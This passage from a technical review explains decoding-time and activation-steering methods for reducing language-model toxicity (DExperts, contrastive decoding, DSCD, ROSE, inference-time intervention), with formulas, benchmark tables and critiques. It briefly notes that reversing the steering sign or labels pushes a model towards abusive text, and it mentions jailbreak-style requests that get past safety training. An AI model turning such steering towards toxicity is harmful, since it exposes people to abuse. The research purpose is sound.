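| Strong signal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| Weak signal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.139 |
| Rare slur | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Word that is rare in all comments | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Word typical of polite comments | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

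DExperts works on rare words because the change it makes to a word's probability depends only on how much more likely the word is in toxic comments than in polite ones. A slur that is ten times as likely in toxic comments keeps 1% of its probability, whereas self-debiasing at its mildest setting left 91% after a tenfold rise in probability. Like GeDi, DExperts also makes some words more likely.

The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's becomes unreliable for tokens that the main model gives a very low probability. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the expert one in ten thousand and the anti-expert one in ten million. The ratio is 1,000, and squaring it gives a factor of a million, so a nonsensical token could become more likely than every sensible one. DExperts therefore applies nucleus sampling to the main model first and adjusts only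 the tokens that remain.

This order also limits what the method can do. If a prompt makes one abusive word 95% likely, that word fills a 90% nucleus by itself, so the program will write it regardless of what the anti-expert predicts.

### Results on GPT-2 Large and GPT-3

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the main model and fine-tuned other copies of GPT-2 on comments from a public Jigsaw competition. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out the rest, which gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

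The DExperts paper followed the standard test procedure with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but ran PPLM on only 1,000 because it was so slow. "Further pretraining" in the table means training GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. The sizes after "DExperts" are those of the added models.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
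|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further pretraining | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

With the large added models, DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. GeDi cut it to 22%, with almost twice the perplexity of DExperts. This may partly come from GeDi's recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words. Small added models reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones but made the text less fluent. They about doubled the time per continuation, from 0.094 to 0.186 seconds, while the large ones raised it to 0.334 seconds.

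Liu and colleagues also had three crowdworkers rate each pair of continuations for 120 of the prompts. The raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than each method it was compared with. Against the unchanged GPT-2, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than the reverse, and they rated the two as equally fluent.

That margin is much smaller than the drop from 52% to 13%, but those percentages measure how often at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If the continuations were independent, about 3% of GPT-2's would be toxic, compared with about 0.5% of those from DExperts. Most pairs would then contain no toxic text.

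DExperts also used the same kind of added models to steer GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online service. This was possible because GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2. The service returned probabilities for just the 100 most likely tokens, so DExperts adjusted only those. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Both tests used non-toxic prompts, which leave the main model many harmless words to choose from. The tests do not show how well DExperts works after a hostile prompt, when the nucleus may contain few harmless words.

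### What each added model contributes

The anti-expert does most of the work. To test it alone, Liu and colleagues used the main model in place of the expert, which changes the formula to

new P = softmax((1 + α) × z − α × z⁻)

This version lowered toxicity probability by 33 percentage points, compared with 39 for the full method with large models. The non-toxic expert, used alone, lowered it by only 6 points. After fine-tuning on 1.4 million harmless comments, the expert still had most of GPT-2's tendency to generate toxic text.

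The comparison is not quite even, because the main model still writes the text in the anti-expert-only version, while the non-toxic expert wrote its text alone. No version combined the main model with the expert and left out the anti-expert, so the results do not show how much the expert could contribute in the formula.

The expert matters more for fluency. Both added models learned the style of online comments, and dividing one probability by the other cancels its effect. Suppose the main model gives a harmless word that is common in comments a probability of 0.02, and both added models give it 0.04. The full formula leaves it at 0.02. Without the expert, the ratio becomes 0.02 / 0.04, and the word falls to 0.005 before rescaling. So the anti-expert-only version penalises some words just for being common in comments, which probably explains its high perplexity. Its text was also more repetitive.

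Subtraction can fail when the main model is unlikely to produce good alternatives. Liu and colleagues also used the method to change the sentiment of GPT-2's text, with models fine-tuned on film reviews. They chose prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts. With both an expert and an anti-expert, 36% of the continuations were positive, compared with 4% with the anti-expert alone, although they ran the anti-expert alone at a weaker setting.

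The labels can also lead DExperts to suppress harmless words. Like GeDi, it would suppress a word such as "gay" if the word were more common in the comments labeled toxic than in those labeled harmless.

### Whether the anti-expert learned toxic language from the comments

To find out how much labelled text the method needs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on samples of different sizes. When the expert and the anti-expert were each trained on 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, DExperts reduced toxicity on 1,000 prompts to about GeDi's level. That is less than 0.4% of the full set of toxic comments, and the fine-tuning took about three minutes. Larger samples reduced toxicity further.

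A few hundred comments are too few to teach a model a language's insults, slurs and threats from scratch. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a sample of 40,960 tokens must leave out at least 18% of the vocabulary. The true share is much higher because comments repeat common words. The anti-expert still has to give every token a probability, and for tokens missing from the sample it can only rely on what it learned before training on the comments.

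The anti-expert began as GPT-2, whose training text included many toxic documents, so the 650 comments may have done little more than make it write in a style it already knew. In that case, the result measures how easily fine-tuning brings back existing knowledge, and it gives little evidence of how many comments a model without that knowledge would need.

Another explanation is that learning to predict a small set of common insults and swearwords could be enough to match GeDi on ordinary prompts, whatever the model knew before. Those words probably account for much of what Perspective scores as toxic, and 650 comments may contain most of them several times.

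The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance at self-diagnosis, yet DExperts reduced toxicity the most when its added models were that size and fine-tuned on the full set of comments. Either the comments supplied the knowledge of toxic language, or the small model already had some that self-diagnosis did not reveal. An anti-expert made from a filtered model would have distinguished these explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not make one.

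Such an anti-expert would have to learn both the missing words and the situations in which people use them. Suppose a filtered main model still gives a slur a probability of 0.002. An expert and an anti-expert made from an unfiltered model might give it 0.0005 and 0.01, a ratio of 1 to 20. With α at 2, the slur would then keep 1/400 of its probability. If the expert and anti-expert were instead made from a filtered model and had learned only that the slur is twice as likely in toxic comments, it would keep a quarter. If the word had appeared in neither model's training data, the ratio would be near 1 and the slur would keep almost all of its probability.

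Filtering toxic text out of the training data would leave some of the knowledge the anti-expert relies on. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", although neither word is offensive. A model can learn how such scenes tend to continue from novels and news reports, many of which pass toxicity filters.

Longpre and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers performed almost as well with moderate filtering. But an anti-expert probably needs more examples than a classifier, because it has to predict which of thousands of words a hostile writer would use next, rather than choose between two labels.

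### Using an anti-expert from another model

A developer could avoid the problem by building the anti-expert from a model that someone else pretrained on unfiltered text. The GPT-3 test shows that the expert and anti-expert don't have to come from the main model, so a pair pretrained on unfiltered text could steer a filtered main model, as an unfiltered guide could in GeDi.

This would put some of the removed knowledge back into the system. The developer would have to keep a model trained to write abuse, and a negative α would steer the filtered model towards toxic text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method in this way.

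The approach also works without a toxic model. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. The difference between their logits reflects everything that tuning changed, including how the model responds to hateful text. With α set to 1, they added this difference to the logits of two larger LLaMA 2 base models. On ToxiGen, the share of toxic outputs fell from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

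These results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. In one published example, the steered model responded to a list of hateful statements about disabled people by writing that it could not agree with them, instead of continuing the list. The method had turned a model that continues text into one that refuses, so much of the steered model's knowledge of what to avoid probably came from the small model's tuning. A base model trained on filtered data could use such a pair too, as long as the small model had learned to recognise hostility from its pretraining and tuning.

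For either kind of pair, all the models must share a vocabulary, as in GeDi. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. If the text so far ends in "hypot", the program finds every valid token that could complete it, groups these tokens by the next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Any two models' predictions for the next byte can then be combined, whatever their vocabularies.

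Generating text this way is slower because the program has to choose each letter separately, but it would allow a pair of models made from GPT-2 to steer a filtered model with a different vocabulary.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the need for high-quality experts as a bottleneck in languages other than English. In a language with few labelled comments, a model pretrained on filtered data might lack both exposure to toxic text and a good anti-expert to compensate.

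### Later tests on GPT-2 and larger models

Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-2 Small and the original small expert and anti-expert. With α set to 1.5, the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 4.2% to zero. But they sampled only one continuation per prompt, so a true rate of about 0.5%, which the 2021 results imply, could easily have produced no toxic continuations.

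On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of continuations were toxic, which Surana and colleagues attribute to the anti-expert's lack of exposure to implicit hate. This is plausible because the anti-expert was trained on openly toxic comments. But they did not run the unmodified GPT-2 on the same prompts, so the rate may be higher only because the prompts are more hostile.

They also report that DExperts made generation ten times slower and took another 60% longer on ToxiGen. Most of that increase comes from their longer ToxiGen continuations, which could run to 30 tokens instead of 20. Harder prompts do not add work, since the formula takes the same number of steps for any prompt. The tenfold slowdown probably reflects their software, because Liu and colleagues measured a twofold slowdown with the same small models.

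The toxicity scores of DExperts and newer methods are not always directly comparable, because their baselines can differ. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a toxicity probability of 0.015 for its own method on GPT-2 Large, compared with the 0.128 that Liu and colleagues reported for DExperts. The unchanged GPT-2 Large scores 0.254 in the 2025 paper and 0.520 in the 2021 one. The newer method still has the larger relative reduction, at 94% compared with 75% for DExperts.

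The best evidence on larger models comes from *UniDetox*, which tested the anti-expert-only version on four base models. It trained the anti-experts on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The table gives results for ToxiGen prompts about disability, a subject those examples don't cover. Detoxify scored the continuations.

| Model | Toxicity probability before | With DExperts | Perplexity before | With DExperts |
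|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17.3 | 28.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 9.9 |

The reductions are smaller than in 2021, partly because these runs left out the expert and limited how much perplexity could rise. The method still reduced toxicity towards a group that its training examples did not cover. An anti-expert therefore learns more than the specific insults in its data, though in these experiments that broader knowledge could have come from unfiltered pretraining.

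The best α also varied between models. One strong setting raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 69 but OPT's only to 26, so a developer has to retune the method for each model. Each new vocabulary also needs its own toxic model.

*UniDetox* proposes a way around both problems, which is to turn the contrast into training text. It samples text from GPT-2 XL, favouring tokens that the original model finds more likely than its toxic copy does, and then fine-tunes other models on the result. The reasoning starts from an approximation for a text x, where θ stands for a model's weights:

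log P_original(x) − log P_toxic(x) ≈ (θ_original − θ_toxic) · ∇ log P_original(x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in weights that would most increase the probability of x. A text scores high if that change points away from the weights of the toxic copy, so training on the text should move a model away from toxicity.

In the strongest setting, this reduced LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability from 0.58 to 0.29 on prompts about the groups covered by the hate speech data. Fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text barely changed the toxicity probability, which suggests that the contrast mattered. But on Falcon-7B, fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text produced about half of the reduction. The method also made LLaMA2's output more repetitive and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 41.7% to 36.3%.

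### Cleaning training data with a small toxic model

A toxic model can also help clean training data for other models. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to rewrite toxic texts while keeping their meaning. As it writes, a smaller model fine-tuned on hate speech lowers the probability of toxic words. Both are Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the rewriting model and 0.5 billion for the toxic one.

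They call their adjustment soft contrastive decoding. DExperts uses the same α at every step, while this method calculates it from δ, a measure of how far apart the two models' predictions are:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the models agree, δ and α are both 0. A δ of 0.5 gives an α of 0.29, and a δ of 5 gives 0.64. The program selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly over the rewriting model. It selects a fraction α of the vocabulary, but at least 10 tokens and at most half the vocabulary. It then lowers each selected token's logit by α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit for that token, and leaves the other logits unchanged.

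The size of the penalty in soft contrastive decoding depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the toxic model. Adding the same number to all of that model's logits would change the penalty, even though it does not change the model's probabilities. DExperts does not have this problem, because a constant added to every logit drops out in softmax.

The program produces 18 rewrites of each text at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, and similarity to the original. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 640 of the cleaned texts. The share of ToxiGen prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%, compared with 42% for UniDetox. The final test also used Detoxify to measure toxicity, which may favour a method that chooses its training text with Detoxify.

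In a simpler version of the pipeline, rewriting with only a prompt reduced the share to 48%, and adding soft contrastive decoding reduced it to 26%. The toxic model therefore produced most of the gain on GPT-2 XL. Ordinary contrastive decoding did slightly better than the soft version on LLaMA2-7B (15% compared with 16–20%) and slightly worse on Falcon-7B. The fine-tuned models also produced much less varied text.

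The cleaning removes hostile words more reliably than hostile ideas. In one published rewrite, the speaker still describes feeling uneasy whenever a Black man enters his bookshop. Training on such text would expose a model to fewer slurs but would still teach it the prejudice.

Shao and colleagues present the cleaned text as ready for pretraining, but they used it only to fine-tune models that had already learned from ordinary web data. Pretraining on rewritten text might have a different effect from pretraining on filtered text, because rewriting changes the wording but keeps what people say about a group. A model pretrained on rewritten text could know the stereotypes but few of the insults, so an anti-expert made from it would have to learn most of the insults from labelled comments.

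## How contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next word

DExperts needs labelled comments and a training run to make its anti-expert. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, avoid both by subtracting the predictions of an existing model, the smallest in the main model's family. They designed the method to make long texts less repetitive and more coherent, and did not measure toxicity. Other researchers have used the same kind of subtraction for detoxification, but they had to find something more toxic to subtract.

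### The score and the cut-off

At each step, the program runs a large and a small model on the text so far and gives each candidate token w a score:

score(w) = log P_large(w) − log P_small(w)

It considers only tokens that pass a plausibility cut-off:

P_large(w) ≥ 0.1 × the highest probability that the large model gives any token

Beam search looks for the continuation with the highest total score. Large and small models tend to make the same mistakes, such as repeating a phrase, but small models make them more often. Repetition therefore gets a low score, while a fact that only the large model has learned gets a high one.

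Like nucleus sampling in DExperts, the cut-off excludes very unlikely tokens, which can get high scores because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had the highest score, although the large model gave it a probability of only three in a billion. The cut-off also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero, lower than that of many bad continuations. But no other token reaches a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is the only candidate left.

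The contrastive decoding score is closely related to the version of DExperts that uses only an anti-expert. As α grows in that version's formula, its ranking of tokens approaches a ranking by the difference between the two models' predictions alone. Contrastive decoding is therefore like DExperts with a very large α and a small ordinary model in place of the toxic one.

### Repetition and drift

Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small, and OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which has about 1% as many parameters. Given the first 32 words of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories, the models wrote continuations of 256 tokens. Human raters judged the text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent, and more fluent 1.4 times as often as less fluent.

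On Wikipedia text, repetitive passages had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human-written ones −3.20, so a search for the most probable text would choose repetition. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's gave 0.21 for the repetitive passages and 0.62 for the human-written ones, so a search for the largest difference would favor the human-written text. Without the cut-off, the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely machine text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

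Contrastive decoding does not remove all repetition. In a published example, its output repeatedly mentions "the Pentagon" and "the drones". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares it with contrastive search, which uses one model and penalises tokens whose activations resemble those of earlier tokens. Four graders preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of pairs.

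### Why subtracting a smaller model need not remove toxicity

The subtraction lowers the score of any word that the small model favours more than the large one does. Its effect on toxicity therefore depends on which model is more toxic. Suppose the text so far is "My brother is an absolute", only two words can follow, and one of them is an insult that the small model is less likely to write than the large one.

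| Next word | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "genius" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.875 | −0.13 |
| "idiot" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

Both words pass the cut-off of 0.07, and contrastive decoding chooses "idiot", although both models give "genius" a higher probability. If the program sampled in proportion to the ratios instead of choosing the word with the best score, the probability of the insult would rise from 30% to 63%. If the small model gave "idiot" a probability of 0.40, the method would choose "genius". If the two models give the same probabilities, the scores are equal and the subtraction doesn't favor either word.

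Models in the same family are usually trained on the same kind of text, so there is no general reason for the smaller one to be more toxic. It may even give rare slurs and coded insults a lower probability than the larger model does, and contrastive decoding would then favour them for the same reason it favours rare facts. The cut-off removes slurs to which the larger model gives a low probability, but it would do so without the subtraction.

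Li and colleagues advise choosing a small model that shows the unwanted behaviour more strongly than the large model does. When they subtracted the predictions of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, MAUVE fell to 0.73 because the trigram model's errors were too different from the large model's.

Filtering the training text of both models would not solve this problem, since the method never relied on their knowledge of toxicity. A more promising pair would be a large filtered model and a small unfiltered one. The small model would give insults a higher probability than the large one would, so subtracting its predictions would make insults less likely without any labelled comments. It would probably also make harmless words less likely if the filter had made them rarer, such as the names of minority groups. Li and colleagues did not test such a pair.

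### Training a toxic copy on the model's own text

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) make the subtracted model more toxic by training it on text that the main model has written. They gave GPT-2 Large the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, collected about 130,000 continuations under many sampling settings, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on them. The fine-tuned model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.59 even on harmless story prompts.

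During generation, GPT-2 Large supplies a shortlist of its k most likely tokens, and the program combines its logits z with the toxic model's logits z⁻:

new P(w) ∝ exp(α × z(w) − z⁻(w)), for tokens on the shortlist

With α at 1, this would be the contrastive decoding score turned into probabilities. Xu and colleagues set α to 0 throughout, so the main model determines which tokens are on the shortlist but does not affect the choice between them. Suppose two shortlisted tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.002 under the main model, and 0.20 and 0.0001 under the toxic model. The program would choose the second token 2,000 times as often as the first, although ordinary sampling from the main model would choose it only once in 500 steps on average. Being on the shortlist is therefore only weak evidence that a token is a good choice.

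The table shows results for a shortlist of ten tokens. Toxicity is the average Perspective score multiplied by 100, and variety is the average share of distinct words and word pairs in the output. For comparison, the table includes PPLM, the slower method that adjusts activations with a toxicity classifier.

| Method | Toxicity, story prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Variety, toxic prompts | Seconds per token |
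|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21.6 | 49.2 | 61.7 | 0.043 |
| PPLM | 18.7 | 46.0 | 18.8 | 0.330 |
| Subtracting the toxic copy | 14.0 | 26.1 | 80.6 | 0.061 |

The method almost halved toxicity on toxic prompts. However, Xu and colleagues appear to have tested it on the same 5,000 prompts that produced the toxic model's training text, so the toxic model would have learned how GPT-2 Large tends to continue them. Toxicity fell by 35% on the story prompts, which are a fairer test. On ten strings of words designed to provoke abuse, the method cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%, the same share as with PPLM.

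The results give little evidence about fluency. Xu and colleagues measured the variety of the output but not its perplexity, and they ran no human evaluation, to avoid exposing annotators to abuse. One would expect a method that prefers unlikely tokens to produce highly varied text. In one of the examples they selected for publication, the model continued a hateful prompt with "This week has reminded white folks everywhere." The share of outputs that mention a minority group also fell by about half, from 0.151% to 0.082% on toxic prompts.

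The method needs no labelled comments, but it uses outside knowledge of toxicity, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective scores to choose the most toxic prompts.

A base model trained on filtered data would write fewer toxic texts to train the copy on. With Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter on C4, 55% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 85% without a filter. If the continuations were independent, about 3% would be toxic with the filter and 7% without it, or roughly 4,000 and 9,500 of 130,000 texts. The real numbers would probably be higher, since Xu and colleagues used harder prompts and longer continuations. A developer could pick out the toxic texts with a classifier, but that would bring labelled data back into the method.

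The copy would at least learn the kinds of abuse that the filtered model still writes, which are the ones to suppress. But if most of its training text were harmless, it would differ little from an ordinary small model. With α at 0, the program would still favour the shortlisted tokens to which the copy gave the lowest probability, so the text would get worse with almost no reduction in toxicity. Setting α to 1 would limit this damage, because the two models' similar predictions would largely cancel out.

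### Contrasting the layers of one model

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes all its predictions from a single model. A language model normally turns only the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token, but the same calculation works on the activations of earlier layers, giving a prediction for each. DoLa, an earlier method for reducing factual errors, contrasts the predictions of late and early layers.

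DSCD, short for "detoxification with self-constrained decoding", uses four layers:

- The toxic layer T is the one whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe text.
- The safety layer S is the one whose prediction differs most from that of T.
- The final layer E gives the model's usual prediction.
- The hallucination layer H is the one whose prediction differs most from that of E.

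The program chooses S and H again for every token. It combines the layers' probabilities q as follows, and keeps the cut-off of 0.1 from contrastive decoding:

q_B(w) = q_H(w) − q_S(w) + q_T(w)

score(w) = log (q_E(w) / q_B(w))

The formula fails when q_B is negative, which the published equations do not prevent. For example, if H, S and T assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10 to a token, q_B is −0.15, and the score would be the logarithm of a negative number. If q_B is positive but close to zero, the score becomes very large for reasons that may be unrelated to toxicity.

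The names of the layers also suggest more than their definitions support. S is defined only by its difference from T, without reference to safety. In the Llama and Mistral models, S was usually an early layer, and an early layer's predictions can be expected to differ from a late layer's on any text. Dong and colleagues report that H and S can be the same layer, in which case they cancel and the formula just subtracts T from E.

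A faster version of DSCD fixes T in advance, at layer 28 of 32 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 27 of 28 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Both versions use pairs of safe and unsafe texts to locate T, so DSCD needs some labelled data but no training. The DSCD paper claims that all earlier decoding methods for detoxification rely on external constraints, but this overlooks self-debiasing.

### What the tests of DSCD measure

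Dong and colleagues tested DSCD mainly on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. The score is the share of answers that a classifier judges safe, averaged over five versions of the test. With a RoBERTa classifier, the slower version of DSCD raised the score from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gains were only 2.9 and 4.9 points. Dong and colleagues call the RoBERTa scores inaccurate because that classifier responds to particular words rather than the meaning of the answer.

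Some of the GPT-4o results are also unreliable. In four rows for DSCD combined with further training on an uncensored Llama 2 model, they match the RoBERTa results in every digit, and two different classifiers are unlikely to agree that closely.

An ablation raises doubts about the mechanism. Dong and colleagues reversed the signs in q_B, which should make the model more harmful. But on the first of the five SafeEdit measures, the reversed version scored 61.0%, compared with 59.3% for DSCD and 51.9% for the unchanged model. Its average over all five was only one point below the unchanged model's. Part of DSCD's gain on the first measure may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual predictions, since any disturbance could break a carefully worded attack.

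Another test measured how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave a higher probability to a safe answer than to an unsafe one. The model did so for 1,062 of 1,350 pairs without DSCD and for 1,077 with it, a gain of 1.1 percentage points.

Only one prompt, an unfinished sentence that invites a swearword, tests toxic language directly. On average across the models, DSCD cut the probability of the swearword by 48.7%, while the reversed version raised it by 11.2%. DSCD did not change the continuation for Mistral-7B-v0.1, the only base model in the comparison. On two other sets of harmful requests, DSCD lowered this model's safety score by 17 points on DangerousQA and 13 on AdvBench when RoBERTa was used to score the answers. With GPT-4o as the scorer, DSCD raised the score by 4 points on DangerousQA and lowered it by 1 on AdvBench.

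DSCD would still find a "toxic" layer in a base model trained on filtered text, because some layer always differs most between two texts. The difference might reflect the topic, or the fact that one text is a refusal and the other a set of instructions. Comparing layers can help identify toxicity only if the model's activations encode it. Wang and colleagues' probes suggest that a model trained on little toxic text encodes it less clearly, so DSCD would get a weaker signal without any indication that it was weak.

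### Effects on other behaviour, and cost

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that change a model's behaviour without training. Two of them, DoLa and ROSE, are contrastive. DoLa contrasts predictions from different layers of the model, while ROSE contrasts the model's prediction with the one it makes when prompted to behave badly, much as self-debiasing does. All four models tested were instruction-tuned.

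In the table, "refusals" is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The other columns give the share of correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, questions that test for stereotypes, and general knowledge questions. The DoLa results are for the version that contrasts layers in the upper half of the model.

| Model | Method | Refusals | Misconceptions | Stereotypes | Knowledge |
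|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.5% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| | DoLa | 70.0% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| | ROSE | 82.5% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 98.5% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 23.7% |
| | DoLa | 98.5% | 31.3% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| | ROSE | 99.0% | 34.8% | 42.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90.5% | 30.7% | 83.7% | 45.4% |
| | DoLa | 91.0% | 31.0% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
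| | ROSE | 83.0% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 88.0% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| | DoLa | 92.5% | 38.2% | 94.2% | 64.6% |
| | ROSE | 70.0% | 53.1% | 86.7% | 48.8% |

DoLa changed little. ROSE made every model better at rejecting misconceptions but worse on stereotypes and general knowledge. ROSE also protected models against attacks, cutting the success rate of one automated attack on Mistral from 78% to 18%. These tests do not measure toxic language. Si and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I cannot", so they would count a harmless answer without such a phrase as a failure.

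Contrastive decoding also slows generation. On Llama 2 7B, an average answer took 8.6 seconds without any method, 10.4 with DoLa and 19.3 with ROSE, which runs the model a second time for every token. DoLa's time per token rose by about 65%, but its answers were shorter, so its total time rose less. Dong and colleagues report a smaller effect on speed for the faster version of DSCD, with total times from 14% below to 16% above those of the unchanged models.

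ROSE made both Llama 3.1 models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Si and colleagues suspect that the prompt asking for bad behaviour seldom produces unsafe answers in these models, which leaves ROSE with little to subtract. A base model trained on filtered data could cause the same problem because it may never have learned to write unsafe text, whereas Llama 3.1 may be able to write it but have been tuned not to.

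## How inference-time intervention shifts a model's activations

Inference-time intervention adds fixed numbers to a model's activations at every step, and the later layers turn the altered activations into different word probabilities. Contrastive decoding instead changes the scores of candidate words after the model has calculated them. Li, Patel and colleagues designed inference-time intervention to make models more truthful (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023), and other researchers have since used it to reduce toxicity.

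### Attention heads and probes

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and successive layers add to that list. Each layer contains attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from the heavily weighted ones into a short list of numbers. LLaMA-7B, the model Li and colleagues used most, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head produces 128 numbers per token.

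A probe can show what a head's numbers encode. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the head's output x for each, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from that output alone:

p(label) = sigmoid(θ · x)

The probe multiplies each number in x by the corresponding weight in θ, adds up the results, and uses the sigmoid function to turn the sum into a probability. If the probe classifies new texts well, the head's output contains information about the label.

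### The method step by step

Li and colleagues took their labelled texts from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. For each pair, they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

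Inference-time intervention ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keeps the best K. The direction in which to shift each head's output can be either the probe's weights or the difference of the class means, which is the average output on true answers minus the average on false ones.

The last ingredient is σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the chosen direction. For every new token, the program adds α standard deviations to the output of each selected head. The full formula for a layer is

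x_new = x + Σ Q_h (Att_h(P_h x) + α × σ_h × θ_h), summed over the heads h

Here x is the long list that enters the layer, P_h converts it to the head's short list, Att_h is the head's calculation, and Q_h converts the result back. The direction θ_h is zero for heads that are not among the best K.

Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and an α of 15, which produces a very large shift. Suppose a head's outputs along the direction average 0 on false answers and 2 on true ones, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The method adds 15 standard deviations, or 18.75, which moves the output far beyond the usual range of either class. With roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, the two averages cannot be more than about two standard deviations apart, so a shift of 15 standard deviations is at least seven times the gap. The model still writes sensible text, probably because the method shifts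 fewer than 5% of the heads.

The shift is the same for every token, so a developer can also write it into the model's weights once. Generation then takes no extra time.

### The result on truthfulness

On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, the method raised the main TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.56 to 2.92, raising perplexity from about 13 to 19.

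Li and colleagues report that 40 labelled samples are enough to find the heads and directions. These samples appear to be questions, each with about seven labelled answers, which makes nearer 300 labelled texts. Three hundred short answers are still too few to teach a model which common beliefs are false, so the labels mainly pick out a distinction that the model already makes.

The choice of direction mattered a good deal. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without any shift, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the difference of the class means, using the best α for each direction. Since the random direction made little difference, disturbing the selected heads was not enough to make the model more truthful.

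### What changes when the labels are toxic and non-toxic

To reduce toxicity with this method, researchers replace the true and false answers with harmless and toxic texts. The formula stays the same, but the direction is now the average output on harmless texts minus the average output on toxic ones.

The labels only identify which texts are toxic and which are not. Swapping them would reverse the direction of the shift and push the model towards toxic text. The method works only if the model's activations already differ between the two kinds of text and shifting them along that difference changes the words it writes.

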